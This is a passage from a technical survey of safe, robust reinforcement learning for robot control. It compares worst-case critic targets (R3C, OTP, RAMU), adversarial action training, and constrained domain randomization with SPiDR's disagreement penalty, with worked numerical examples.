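| RC (nominal reward, worst cost) | 50 | 15 | 20.80 | careful |
| Average reward, worst cost | 44 | 15 | 14.86 | careful |
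| R3C (worst reward, worst cost) | 38 | 15 | 8.92 | careful |

With these numbers, only the methods that use the worst cost rank the careful action highest. Method R uses a pessimistic estimate of reward, but its target does not include the cost of 15. Full averaging includes that cost but dilutes it with the two lower ones.

### Two descriptions of the soft-robust variant

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a soft-robust variant, SR3C, but they describe it in two different ways. In their table of algorithms, it has a soft-robust return and a robust constraint, which would mean averaging the reward values but taking the highest cost value. In the text, they say it takes the mean over the uncertainty set instead of the infimum and supremum, which would mean averaging both the reward and cost values.

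In the worked example, the table's description gives a target of 14.86 and the text's gives 22.12, and these lead to different actions. The ambiguity also affects how to interpret SR3C's competitive scores on held-out dynamics. If SR3C averages costs, the scores suggest that an average constraint can work nearly as well as a worst-case one. If it takes the worst cost, they are evidence only about softening the reward. The team ran SR3C only with D4PG, so there is no second set of results to help resolve the ambiguity.

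### Fitting the targets into D4PG and DMPO

The two underlying algorithms choose actions differently. D4PG (Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradient) trains a policy that outputs one action for each state. Training shifts that action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate and adds random noise for exploration.

DMPO, a version of Maximum a-Posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), uses a stochastic policy. For each state, the algorithm samples 20 actions, gives exponentially more weight to those with higher values, and trains the policy network to imitate the weighted sample without moving far from the previous policy.

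Both algorithms update the actor using only the critic's values, so the robust versions can keep that update unchanged. Each critic predicts a distribution over 51 possible values between −150 and 150, and training moves this distribution towards the worst-case target. The other main change is that λ now responds to the worst-case cost estimate. On held-out dynamics, R3C had a lower average overshoot than plain constrained training with both algorithms.

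It is unclear how many steps each target covers in the D4PG version. Its listed settings include five-step transitions, which would normally mean that a target adds up five recorded rewards before using the critic's prediction, but the stored records and the equations describe single steps. If the branching occurs only at the end of five nominal steps, the worst case applies to one transition in five, and the D4PG policies trained against weaker changes than the equations suggest.

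### Robust MPO and the comparison with domain randomization

The idea of taking the worst value over several next states came from earlier work on reinforcement learning without constraints. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) added it to MPO, along with a soft-robust version that averages over the next states instead. In each task, both versions used three values of one physical property in their targets, and the team tested the resulting policies on three other values.

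The worst-case version earned more reward than ordinary MPO on held-out dynamics in all nine simulated tasks. The soft-robust version beat ordinary MPO in eight of the nine but did not outperform the worst-case version. In a test with finer steps between the altered values, the soft-robust version did better under mild changes but fell behind as the changes grew.

The method also worked on a much more complex machine, a simulated robotic hand that turns a cube using 20-dimensional actions. The training cubes had half-widths of 2.5, 2.2 and 2.0 cm, and the test cubes had half-widths of 2.1, 1.8 and 1.5 cm. Worst-case training beat the ordinary version, especially on the smaller cubes.

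Robust MPO trains on three next states for every action, so its advantage could come from having more data. To check this, the team trained ordinary MPO for three times as many episodes in the nominal simulator, but this did not improve its scores on held-out dynamics. The advantage could also come from more varied data, so they compared robust MPO with domain randomization on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. With the same three physical values, domain randomization earned significantly less reward than robust MPO's worst-case training. Using 100 values on the pendulum task improved domain randomization's results, but it still did not outperform robust MPO with three.

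This is evidence for worst-case training, but the choice of test masses probably favored it. The pendulum policies were trained with ball masses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 kg and tested at 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 kg. If the heaviest ball is usually the hardest to swing up, the worst-case target mostly uses the 1.4 kg simulator, the closest to the test masses. Domain randomization with three equally likely values spends two thirds of its training on lighter balls. Randomizing around the heavy end, as a designer who expected heavier balls could do, would be a stronger baseline.

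The comparison also measures only reward, so it gives no direct evidence about constraint violations. On the walker, worst-case training produced a policy that drags one leg, while ordinary MPO learned a regular gait. The reward scores do not show whether the dragging gait would keep the joints below a speed limit.

In the first version of the paper, the soft-robust policies also beat domain randomization by a wide margin, which is surprising because both methods average over the same simulators. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of averaging. Domain randomization computes an error for each simulator's data and averages the errors, while soft-robust training averages the next-state values first and then computes a single error.

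For a squared-error loss at the same state and action, however, the order does not affect the update. If the critic predicts 50 and the three targets are 40, 44 and 48, the errors are −10, −6 and −2. They average −6, which is also the error relative to the mean target of 44. The difference more likely comes from the states in the data, since only domain randomization runs whole episodes in the altered simulators.

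### What the simulators must be able to do

To produce the extra next states, the algorithm has to set a simulator to any state the policy reaches and then run it under other physics. Queeney and colleagues object that this rules out training on data from real hardware. They add that robustness to a few chosen parameters may not help when the designer cannot predict what kind of disturbance will occur.

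A learned model can remove part of this requirement. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues imagined a factory in which several robots do the same job with slightly different dynamics, and proposed training a separate transition model on each robot's past data. They tested the idea on simulated data from cartpoles with different pole lengths and pendulums with different masses, using between 100 and a million data points for each length or mass. The smallest datasets gave poor models and poor policies. With more data, the policies outperformed those trained with the true simulators, particularly under large changes. With still more data, the two performed alike. The team hypothesized that slightly wrong models add useful adversarial examples close to the nominal next state. This experiment also measured only reward, and the policies still needed a nominal simulator to act in.

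Copying a state between bodies can cause problems even in simulation. The quadruped's training set includes shin lengths of 0.25 and 0.70. If the long-legged robot starts with the short-legged robot's joint angles and body height, its feet may be below the floor, and the simulated contact forces could then throw it upwards. The next state would be an artefact of the copying and contain little information about how a long-legged robot walks.

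Computation also limits the number of simulators, because each one adds a physics step to every action and a critic evaluation to every target. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues tried larger sets, got similar results, and settled on three to save computation. Three simulators can cover three values of one property, but covering every combination of three values for five properties would take 243. Bossens argues that using only a few simulators narrows the range of changes a policy can withstand, and prefers a set containing all models within some distance of one estimated from data. But Bossens also notes that R3C doesn't need explicit transition probabilities, which makes it practical for large control problems.

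### States the policy never visits

Branching for only one step is a more fundamental limitation. After one step, a walker with a torso of 0.34 is almost where it would have been with a torso of 0.30, but after 100 steps it might have settled into a gait that the nominal walker never uses. The robust target can reflect these long-term effects only through the critics' values at the branched states, and those values are reliable only if the buffer contains experience from similar states.

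Suppose a walker incurs a cost when it leans by more than 10 degrees. In the nominal simulator, the policy keeps the lean below 3 degrees. A longer torso adds 1 degree at every step, and the policy fails to correct it. The branched next states have leans of up to 4 degrees, so no record contains a violation and the cost critic is unlikely to predict one. But in a full episode, the walker with the longer torso would pass 10 degrees within about ten steps.

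Early in training, the policy may fall often enough to fill the buffer with large leans. But a buffer of a million steps holds only the latest 1,000 episodes, so once the policy is stable in the nominal simulator, safe records gradually replace those leans. Domain randomization would run the longer walker for the whole episode and record the violation, although averaging might give it too little weight.

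Mankowitz and colleagues use this restriction to explain why λ can stay above zero after a policy meets its budget in the nominal simulator. The policy has only next-state samples from the other simulators, not full trajectories, so it may still violate the constraint in those simulators. The restriction tends to make the policy not cautious enough, whereas the minimum and maximum tend to make it too cautious. The second effect seems to have dominated in at least one walker task, where costs were well below the budget.

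### A worst case that no simulator produces

In the worked example, the third simulator has both the lowest reward value and the highest cost value, so the R3C target of 8.92 is a correct estimate for that simulator. If the second and third simulators swapped cost values, the lowest reward value would still be 38 and the highest cost value would still be 15, so the target would remain 8.92, but no simulator would produce it. The second simulator would give 1 + 0.99 × (44 − 30) = 14.86, and the third would give 1 + 0.99 × (38 − 22) = 16.84.

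Bossens proposes using one worst-case model for the whole Lagrangian, the one with the lowest V − λV_C. In the example with swapped costs, this selects the second simulator, giving a target of 14.86. In experiments on inventory management and navigation, Bossens got the best overall results by combining this idea with an adversary that starts from the nominal model and gradually makes the dynamics harder.

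With a shared model, however, the choice of model depends on λ. In the same example, the third simulator has the lowest combined value whenever λ is below 1.5. The algorithm would then use that simulator's cost value of 11, even though the second simulator's is 15. With a budget of 12, the constraint would appear to be met and λ would fall further. R3C uses the cost value of 15 regardless of λ.

Separate worst cases cause a different difficulty when the policy improves. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, point out that robust value iteration, the standard way of computing a best policy from worst-case values, cannot be applied to the combined objective even when λ is fixed. Suppose a step leads to state A in one simulator and to state B in another, again with λ = 2 and an immediate reward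 of 1:

| | Reward value | Cost value | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 38 | 8 | 22 |
| State B | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| State A after a policy change | 36 | 6 | 24 |

R3C takes the reward from A and the cost from B, so the target for the earlier step is 8.92. The policy then changes its action in A. This lowers both the reward and the cost there, and raises the combined value of A from 22 to 24. But the target for the earlier step falls to 1 + 0.99 × (36 − 30) = 6.94, because R3C uses the lower reward from A but still takes the cost from B. In an ordinary MDP, raising the value of a later state can never lower the value of an earlier one, and methods that improve a policy state by state rely on this.

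RC has the same weakness if A is the nominal next state, because it would also take the reward from A and the cost from B. Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm avoids the combined value. It reduces the worst-case cost while the constraint is violated and otherwise improves the worst-case return.

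## Training for robustness from a single environment

R3C compares several next states for each action, so it needs a simulator that can repeat a step under altered physics. A team that trains on a real robot, or in a simulator whose physics it cannot edit, gets only one next state per action. Two methods by Queeney and co-authors work with that single next state, altering it after it is recorded and only to compute the critics' targets. In an older approach, a learned opponent disturbs the robot during training by sometimes overriding its actions.

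### Optimal Transport Perturbations

Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP), the method of Queeney and colleagues, is a form of worst-case training. Its uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) contains every transition model within a distance ε of the nominal one. This distance is the optimal transport cost, the least total effort needed to turn one model's distribution over next states into the other's, where d(s′, s̃) is the effort of moving a unit of probability from s′ to s̃. If both models are deterministic and predict next states s′ and s̃, the distance between them is d(s′, s̃).

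This distance suits deterministic simulators. A more common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can be infinite when one model allows a next state that the other rules out, as happens whenever two deterministic models predict different next states.

In their experiments, Queeney and colleagues compare the size of the movements from the current state s:

d(s′, s̃) = average over coordinates i of ((s̃ᵢ − sᵢ) / (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) − 1)²

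Suppose a joint turns from 0.50 to 0.60 radians in one step. If the alternative next state is 0.602, the movement is 2% larger, so the distance for this coordinate is 0.02², or 0.0004.

Finding the worst model in the set would normally require a search over probability distributions for every state and action. The paper's main theorem replaces this with a search over shifts of the observed next state:

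highest E[V_c(s′)] over models in 𝒫(s, a) = highest E[V_c(g(s′))] over shifts g with E[d(s′, g(s′))] ≤ ε

Here V_c(s′) is the cost critic's prediction for a next state, averaged over the actions the policy might take there. The next states on the left side of the equation come from the worst model, while those on the right come from the nominal environment, and the function g moves each one to a worse state nearby. For reward, the same equation holds with "lowest" in place of "highest". The theorem assumes that the critics' values are continuous, or at least jump only in a harmless direction, and that a worst-case rearrangement of probability exists. The second assumption holds if the set of states is closed and bounded.

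Queeney and colleagues prove that the two searches have the same answer by adding a penalty for distance. For any given penalty weight, both searches reduce to finding the shifted state that maximizes the cost value minus the penalty for reaching it.

But the equality can fail in a deterministic simulator. Suppose the state has one coordinate, ε is 0.0004, and the cost critic predicts 40 if the movement grows by at least 4% and 0 otherwise. A model that adds 4% a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise has an average distance of 0.25 × 0.0016 = 0.0004, so it is in the set, and its expected cost value is 10. But the one observed next state can be shifted by at most 2%, which gives a cost value of 0. The proof does not account for cases like this, in which the worst model has to split the probability between two states. With continuous random noise in the dynamics, g could split it by shifting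 some samples and leaving others alone. All five tasks that Queeney and colleagues test are deterministic, so the shifts may understate the worst case in them.

### Training the shift networks

To find the shifts, OTP trains two small neural networks alongside the policy and critics. One network, δ_r, learns shifts that lower the reward critic's value, and the other, δ_c, learns shifts that raise the cost critic's value. Each takes the state, action and next state as input and gives a percentage change for every coordinate. The shifted next state is

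s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ)

and the cost target becomes

cost target = c + γV_c(s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ_c))

The policy collects data in the nominal environment as usual, so the robot never experiences the shifts used in the updates. For each update, the algorithm draws 256 records from the replay buffer and adjusts the shift networks. It then computes the reward and cost targets from the shifted states, updates the critics, and finally updates the policy.

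Queeney and colleagues limit the average size of the shifts to 2%, measured as a root mean square over all records and coordinates, and enforce this with a separate multiplier for each network. They also clip each shift to between −4% and 4%. Because the 2% limit applies to the average, a network can make larger shifts where they do more damage and smaller ones elsewhere, which may recover some of the worst case that a separate limit for each step would miss.

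The guarantee for every model in the set requires calculating the worst shift exactly, but the shift networks only approximate it. Queeney and colleagues point out that a network whose shifts exceed the size limit just adds robustness. Failing to find the most harmful shift is more dangerous, because it makes the policy look safer than it is.

Like R3C, OTP keeps separate worst cases for reward and cost.

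### Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty

The second method, Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU), draws its shifts at random instead of learning them. For each record, Queeney and Benosman draw five vectors x and use each one to compute a next state, s + (s′ − s)(1 + x). Every component of x is uniform between −20% and 20%, so the average shift is 10% in size. Each x corresponds to a slightly different transition model, so the random draws define a probability distribution over models.

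The five next states give five ordinary Bellman targets. Their mean would be a soft-robust target and their maximum a worst-case cost target. RAMU uses a weighted average that lies between the two. It sorts the cost targets from highest to lowest and gives the i-th of n targets the weight

wᵢ = g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n)

where g is now a distortion function, which rises from 0 to 1. If g(u) = u, all the weights are equal. Queeney and Benosman use the Wang transform, which comes from insurance pricing:

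g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Setting η to 0 gives the mean, and higher values put more weight on the worst targets.

Queeney and Benosman set η to 0.75. The first weight is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2) + 0.75) = Φ(−0.84 + 0.75) = Φ(−0.09) = 0.46, so the worst of the five targets gets a weight of 0.46 instead of 0.20. The table applies all five weights to an example.

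| Rank | Cost target | g(i/5) | Weight | Weight × target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 30 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 5 (best) | 14 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

The weighted target is 24.0, compared with a mean of 20 and a maximum of 30. If the discounted budget were 22 and these targets were typical of the start of an episode, the policy would meet the budget under averaging but exceed it under both RAMU and the maximum. RAMU sorts reward targets from lowest to highest, so the lowest gets the weight of 0.46.

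### A worst case over distributions

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU solves a distributionally robust problem, in which an adversary changes how likely the models are, within limits that depend on the risk measure. The adversary cannot pick a single worst model. In the example with five targets, it can give any one of them a weight of at most 0.46, any two a combined weight of at most 0.69, and any three at most 0.84. The most harmful choice within these limits gives the largest weight to the worst target, the next largest to the second worst, and so on. RAMU finds this choice directly by sorting, so it doesn't have to train an adversary and avoids the instability of doing so.

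Queeney and Benosman also prove that the RAMU update is a contraction, by treating each allowed reweighting as one blended transition model. In this sense RAMU is also a worst-case method, with a smaller uncertainty set made of these blended models.

Its guarantee is correspondingly weaker. A policy that meets the RAMU constraint keeps its average cost within budget under the least favourable reweighting of the random models. But a real machine corresponds to only one model, and its cost can exceed the budget if that model is among the worst in the distribution.

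RAMU uses only five samples, which makes it milder still. If the targets follow a normal distribution, the exact Wang transform gives a value η = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. Five samples often miss the worst targets, so the weighted target is on average only about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean. Queeney and Benosman call the estimate consistent, meaning it approaches the exact value as the number of samples grows, but they kept five because more samples brought no meaningful improvement.

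### Why random shifts have to be larger

Random shifts partly cancel, so RAMU's average shift of 10% is less harsh than it looks next to OTP's 2%. If a state has 18 coordinates, like the walker's, and a harmful shift of 1% in any coordinate raises the predicted cost by 0.1, OTP can raise the cost by 3.6 by shifting all 18 coordinates by 2% in the harmful direction. RAMU shifts some coordinates in a harmful direction and others in a helpful one, so the total change in cost varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The exact Wang transform adds 0.75 standard deviations, or 3.7, to the predicted cost. With five samples, the increase is about 2.6.

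In this example the two methods are almost equally pessimistic, even though one shift is five times the size of the other, so the percentages are a poor guide to which method is more cautious. The comparison also depends on the number of coordinates, because each extra coordinate adds more pessimism to OTP than to RAMU.

If the critic's value changes linearly with the shift, as in this example, the plain mean over many random shifts equals the nominal value. A version of RAMU that uses the plain mean should then behave much like ordinary constrained training, but it was noticeably safer on altered robots. Some of the benefit may therefore come from random shifts smoothing the critics, independently of pessimism.

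### Shifts that do not match a physical change

The main advantage of both methods is that the designer does not have to guess which physical property will change. But the shifts may have little in common with the change that eventually occurs.

Suppose a motor pushes a block across a frictionless surface with a fixed force. If the block becomes 25% heavier, its acceleration falls by 20%, so its velocity changes 20% less in each step. Its position after one step is almost the same as the lighter block's, because position depends mostly on the velocity the block already had. The added mass therefore shifts the velocity coordinate of the next state by −20% of its usual change, and the position coordinate by about 0.

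The quadruped tests change the density of the torso by up to 50%, which is at the edge of RAMU's range and far outside OTP's. OTP clips individual shifts at 4%, so it covers a block that is at most about 4% heavier. The theorem does not extend to the quadruped tests, so only the experiments can support a claim of success there. OTP may still help with larger changes because it applies a harmful shift at every step, whereas extra mass hurts in some states and helps in others. The critics add up many small losses, and the total could match the loss from a larger change that is harmful only in some states.

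The percentage form also rules out some ordinary disturbances. If a cart stands still, then s′ = s, and the shifted state equals the recorded one whatever the percentage. Neither method can therefore represent a steady wind that would push the cart sideways from that state. A shift of a few percent also can't reproduce the reversed movement that a late control signal might cause.

However, the sets include transitions that no machine could produce. A shift can lengthen the left knee's movement and shorten the right knee's, or move a joint further than its velocity allows. Guarding against such transitions may reduce reward without making the robot safer. A designer who knows something about the likely changes could choose a different function d for OTP or a different distribution for RAMU. Both papers allow for this, but their experiments use the generic percentage shifts throughout.

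Both methods also modify only one step at a time, so their critics, like R3C's, are not trained on states that only an altered robot would reach.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use an even more generic form of pessimism. They add a penalty to each target in proportion to the size of the critic's weights, without computing an altered next state. At any point in training, this penalty is the same for every state and action, so it raises all the cost estimates together and seems to work much like a smaller budget. Their experiments do not isolate its effect, because they also varied gravity when training their own method but not the baselines.

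### An opponent that takes over the controls

Adversarial training applies disturbances to the machine itself. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained a second policy, the adversary, to reduce the main policy's reward. In one version, the adversary's action ā replaces the main policy's action a with probability α. In the other, the robot always carries out a blend of the two, (1 − α)a + αā. They liken replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as the effect of extra mass. On simulated bodies with masses that were absent from training, both versions earned more reward than ordinary training in most tasks.

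Queeney and Benosman adapted the replacement version to safety by training the adversary to raise cost. At each step, the adversary takes over with 5% probability, and the resulting transition goes into the replay buffer. The adversary has the same kind of network as the policy and gets one update for every ten policy updates. The policy acts alone in testing. Queeney and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a probability of 10%, the default used by Tessler and colleagues.

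Every disturbance here is something the robot can do, unlike a percentage shift. The episode also continues from wherever the adversary leaves the robot, so the buffer contains stumbles and recoveries that a well-behaved policy would rarely produce.

The replacement version also has an uncertainty set, although the designer chooses only α. Each model in the set gives the next state the distribution

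(1 − α)p(· | s, a) + αp(· | s, ā)

for some adversarial action ā. Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm for the replacement version converges to the best policy against the worst such interference, provided that every calculation is exact. They describe the version with neural networks as a heuristic.

When the policy has a cost constraint, a perfect adversary trying to raise the cost would find a fixed policy's highest cost over the set. A learned adversary is imperfect, so the cost it causes is only a lower bound on the worst case.

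This guarantee covers only interference through the robot's own motors for a limited share of the time, so it doesn't extend to changes in the robot's body. With α at 10%, every model in the set leaves at least 90% of the probability where the nominal model puts it, whereas a heavier torso alters nearly every transition. The disturbance can also act only in directions the motors can push, so a robot with no sideways actuator never experiences a sideways shove. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up handling some kinds of worst-case perturbation in return for having a single number to set.

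### The cost of an adversary during training

During adversarial training, the adversary raises the cost incurred by the machine that is learning. Queeney and colleagues measured the cost in the nominal environment at the end of training, including the adversary's interventions. In the quadruped tasks, adversarial training had the highest cost of the methods they compared, even though its finished policies had almost no cost in the test environments. OTP had the lowest training cost. Its policies learn to stay well within the budget under imagined shifts, which gives them a safety margin in the nominal environment.

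A policy trained with an adversary can have many violations in training and few at test time. At a rate of 10%, the adversary takes over about 100 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. If each intervention causes one violation, the adversary alone uses up the budget of 100, so the policy must cause none of its own. Without the adversary at test time, those 100 violations no longer occur. The policy is then safer than the budget requires, and it may have given up reward to get there.

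These extra violations waste only computing time in a simulator, but on hardware they wear out joints or break the robot, and they continue for as long as the adversary is active. This is a serious objection to the method for a team whose one environment is a real machine.

One remedy is to let the policy collect data alone and include the adversary only in the learning updates. Tessler and colleagues tried this with both versions. The blended version kept most of its advantage, but the replacement version lost it, so the replacement version's benefit depended on the adversary acting during data collection. A blended adversary used only in the updates might therefore suit real hardware better, but the evidence for it comes from simulation and concerns reward. Queeney and co-authors used only the replacement version in their constrained experiments.

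A stronger adversary isn't always better either. On the pendulum-balancing task, the replacement version did worse than ordinary training, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn the task. In theory, the replacement version should perform the same whether the policy or the adversary gets more updates, but in their experiments, giving the adversary more updates reduced performance.

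### Other adversaries

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an adversary that applies bounded disturbances directly to a simulated robot's torso, rather than through its motors, to destabilize it and end the episode early. This allows pushes that the motors could not produce, but doing the same on hardware would require a machine to push the robot. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train against an adversary that corrupts only the sensor readings, so their results do not show how a policy copes with changed dynamics.

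The adversary's objective matters as much as its methods. In *A Unified Bellman Operator*, some robust policies face an adversary that minimizes the combined Lagrangian objective of reward and cost. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) warns that such an adversary can miss the worst case for safety. Bossens's shared worst-case model has the same weakness because λ affects which model is chosen. An adversary trained on cost alone, like the one in Queeney and co-authors' experiments, avoids this problem.

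## Randomizing the simulator under a safety constraint

Domain randomization also trains a policy for altered physics, but it runs whole episodes in altered simulators instead of adjusting the critics' targets or adding an opponent. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomization, which varies lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, the relevant kind here, which varies physical properties such as masses, joint friction and contact forces. Dynamics randomization is easy to combine with a cost budget, but the resulting policy can still exceed that budget on a real machine. SPiDR (2025) tries to prevent this by raising the cost wherever the randomized simulators' predictions differ.

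### Constrained domain randomization

The designer chooses which physical parameters ξ to vary, such as torso mass and floor friction, and a probability distribution μ over their values. Each draw of ξ gives a simulator with its own transition model p_ξ. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the constrained problem as

maximize over π: average over ξ of J_r(π, p_ξ)

subject to: average over ξ of J_c(π, p_ξ) ≤ d

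They treat μ as a prior, a statement of what the designer believes about the real machine before testing it.

The algorithm draws many values of ξ, runs the current policy in the simulator under each one, and pools the records. It trains the critics on this pool with ordinary Bellman targets and adjusts λ according to the average cost. The rest of the constrained actor-critic algorithm stays the same.

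The main advantage is that the policy runs under altered physics for full episodes, so the buffer contains gradual failures that R3C's one-step branches miss, such as the walker with the longer torso leaning further and further. The method also avoids the impossible bodies that a rectangular uncertainty set includes.

The method is also fast to run, because the episodes are independent and a graphics card can simulate thousands of them in parallel. As and colleagues trained policies in under an hour on one consumer card, using 5 million steps with SAC (an actor-critic method) or 200 million with PPO. The method doesn't require searching for a worst model or balancing an adversary against the policy. It also fits existing practice. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that most approaches to learning complex robot skills rely on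 domain randomization. For teams that already use it, a cost constraint is a small addition to their pipeline.

### When the average cost is misleading

A policy can meet the budget on average and still exceed it in one of three simulators, as the earlier example showed. If the real machine behaves like that simulator, longer training won't push the policy to correct the violation, because the average is already within budget.

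A policy that reacts only to the current state also can't distinguish between simulators. Suppose that in some pose a light robot needs a gentle push and a heavy robot needs a strong one, and that the wrong push loses either robot at least δ of reward. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) prove that any such policy loses at least δ/2 on one of the two robots, however much data it trains on. They add that if the safe actions differ between the robots, the policy will take unsafe actions on at least one of them. A policy with memory could infer which robot it controls from the effects of its previous actions. As and colleagues acknowledge this but use memoryless policies for simplicity.

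The real machine may also lie outside the randomized family. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim of domain randomization as training over a range broad enough to include the real world, but varying the parameters can reproduce only effects that the simulator models. If the simulator has no motor delay, for example, changing the mass and friction will not add one.

As and colleagues construct a small example of this problem. A policy starts in state 0 and takes one action, which moves it to state 1 or state 2, where it stays for the rest of the episode. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 gives neither. With γ = 0.99, reaching state 1 has a discounted cost of 99. The table uses a mismatch of 0.1 between the simulated and real probabilities.

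| Action | Chance of state 1 in simulation | Simulated cost | Chance of state 1 in reality | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 59.4 | 0.7 | 69.3 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.6 | 59.4 |

In simulation, the bold action just meets the budget of 59.4 and earns more reward, so domain randomization always chooses it, and its real cost exceeds the budget by 9.9. Any smaller mismatch causes the same failure, with a proportionally smaller excess. As and colleagues attribute the failure to both averaging and mismatch, but all the simulators in this example are identical, so averaging does not contribute and no choice of μ would help.

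Widening the ranges doesn't always work. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in stages to 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded their budget in a more detailed simulator that included tyre forces. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that very wide ranges can also include scenarios that no policy can solve, which makes training noisier and performance worse.

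### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". It starts from a bound on the cost under the real dynamics p*:

J_c(π, p*) ≤ average over ξ of J_c(π, p_ξ) + γL/(1 − γ) × average of D_W(p_ξ, p*)

D_W is the Wasserstein distance, the optimal transport cost when the effort of moving probability equals the distance moved. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. If L is 100, moving the state by 0.01 changes the expected future cost by at most 1. The last average is over the simulators and the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in them, with less weight on later steps.

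The proof uses episodes that start in the simulator and switch to the real machine at some step. Delaying the switch by one step replaces one real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected cost from the next state onwards by at most L × D_W. Adding up these changes over the episode, with discounting, gives the second term of the bound.

In the example, the simulated and real models differ only in the first transition. A tenth of the probability moves from state 2 to state 1, a distance of 1, so D_W is 0.1. The future cost is 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so L is 100. The second term is therefore 0.99 × 100 × 0.1 = 9.9, and the bound for the bold action is 59.4 + 9.9 = 69.3, which equals its real cost.

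A designer who knew L and D_W could add a penalty of γL × D_W to the cost of every step and train with the original budget. The bold action would then exceed the budget at 69.3, and the careful one would stay just within it at 59.4. As et al. propose a penalty of this kind, using the largest distance over all values of ξ.

But their formula has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. This seems to be a mistake in converting the bound into a cost per step. It only makes the constraint stricter, but in the example it would raise the penalty to 990 and rule out the careful action too. The mistake doesn't affect the practical algorithm, which replaces the whole penalty with an estimate that has an adjustable weight.

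### Estimating the gap from disagreement

L and D_W both depend on the real dynamics, so a designer can't calculate them from simulators alone. SPiDR instead measures how much the simulators' predictions differ. It applies the same action from the same state in n simulators drawn from μ, computes the variance of their predictions for each coordinate of the next state, and adds the variances to get v(s, a).

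For example, four simulators might predict the following values for a state with two coordinates:

| Coordinate | Four predictions | Mean | Squared deviations | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0 | 0.020 |
| Second | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.005 |

The disagreement v is 0.020 + 0.005 = 0.025. SPiDR then replaces the cost c with

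penalized cost = c + κv

where κ is the pessimism weight. With κ = 2, the penalty is 0.05, so a step without a violation costs 0.05 and a step with one costs 1.05.

If v stays at 0.025 for an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalties add up to 50. A policy with 60 violations then has a penalized cost of 110, which exceeds a budget of 100, so λ rises. The policy can respond by committing fewer violations or by moving in ways that the simulators predict more consistently. A steadier gait with a v of 0.010 would lower the total to 80 with the same 60 violations.

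The penalty varies between states, whereas a smaller budget would require the same extra caution everywhere, even where the simulators are accurate. For a pole on a cart, As and colleagues found that disagreement among the simulators was greatest near the upright position, where small differences in physics determine which way the pole falls. Stronger pushes also increased the disagreement.

Variance is a convenient measure of disagreement, but it depends on the units. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so the designer has to scale the coordinates sensibly. Variance also grows with the square of the disagreement. If every prediction moves halfway to the mean, the distances between predictions halve, but v falls to a quarter. A κ large enough for big disagreements may therefore be too small for slight ones.

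### The algorithm line by line

SPiDR changes only the way training data is collected:

1. Choose κ, μ and a starting policy. Draw N simulators in which to run episodes, and n comparison simulators for each of them.
2. In all N simulators in parallel, start an episode with an empty record.
3. At each step, let the policy choose an action a in the current state s.
4. Run the episode's own simulator for one step to get the next state, the reward r and the cost c.
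5. Copy s into the n comparison simulators and run each for one step with the same action a.
6. Compute v from the n resulting states, and replace c with c + κv.
7. Save the state, action, reward and penalized cost, and continue from the next state in the episode's own simulator.
8. Pass the saved episodes to any algorithm for constrained MDPs, which improves the policy while keeping the average penalized cost within d.

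Without steps 5 and 6, this is ordinary constrained domain randomization. The later steps make no assumptions about the learning algorithm, and As and colleagues combined SPiDR with SAC and PPO and with three ways of enforcing the constraint. They also trained a policy that takes only camera images as input, and computed the penalty from the simulator's true state.

Like R3C, SPiDR needs a simulator that can copy a state and repeat an action under different physics. If copying a state between differently shaped bodies introduces artefacts, SPiDR would count them as disagreement. Unlike R3C, SPiDR runs its episodes under randomized physics, so its critics also learn from states that only an altered robot would reach.

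### The assumptions behind the safety theorem

As and colleagues prove that if a policy's average penalized cost is at most d in simulation, its cost on the real machine is also at most d. This holds because the penalized cost is at least as large as the bound, which is at least as large as the real cost. The guarantee also covers policies that earn less than the highest possible reward.

However, the theorem applies to the exact penalty, which contains L and D_W, whereas the algorithm uses κv. The guarantee carries over only if κv is at least as large as the exact penalty.

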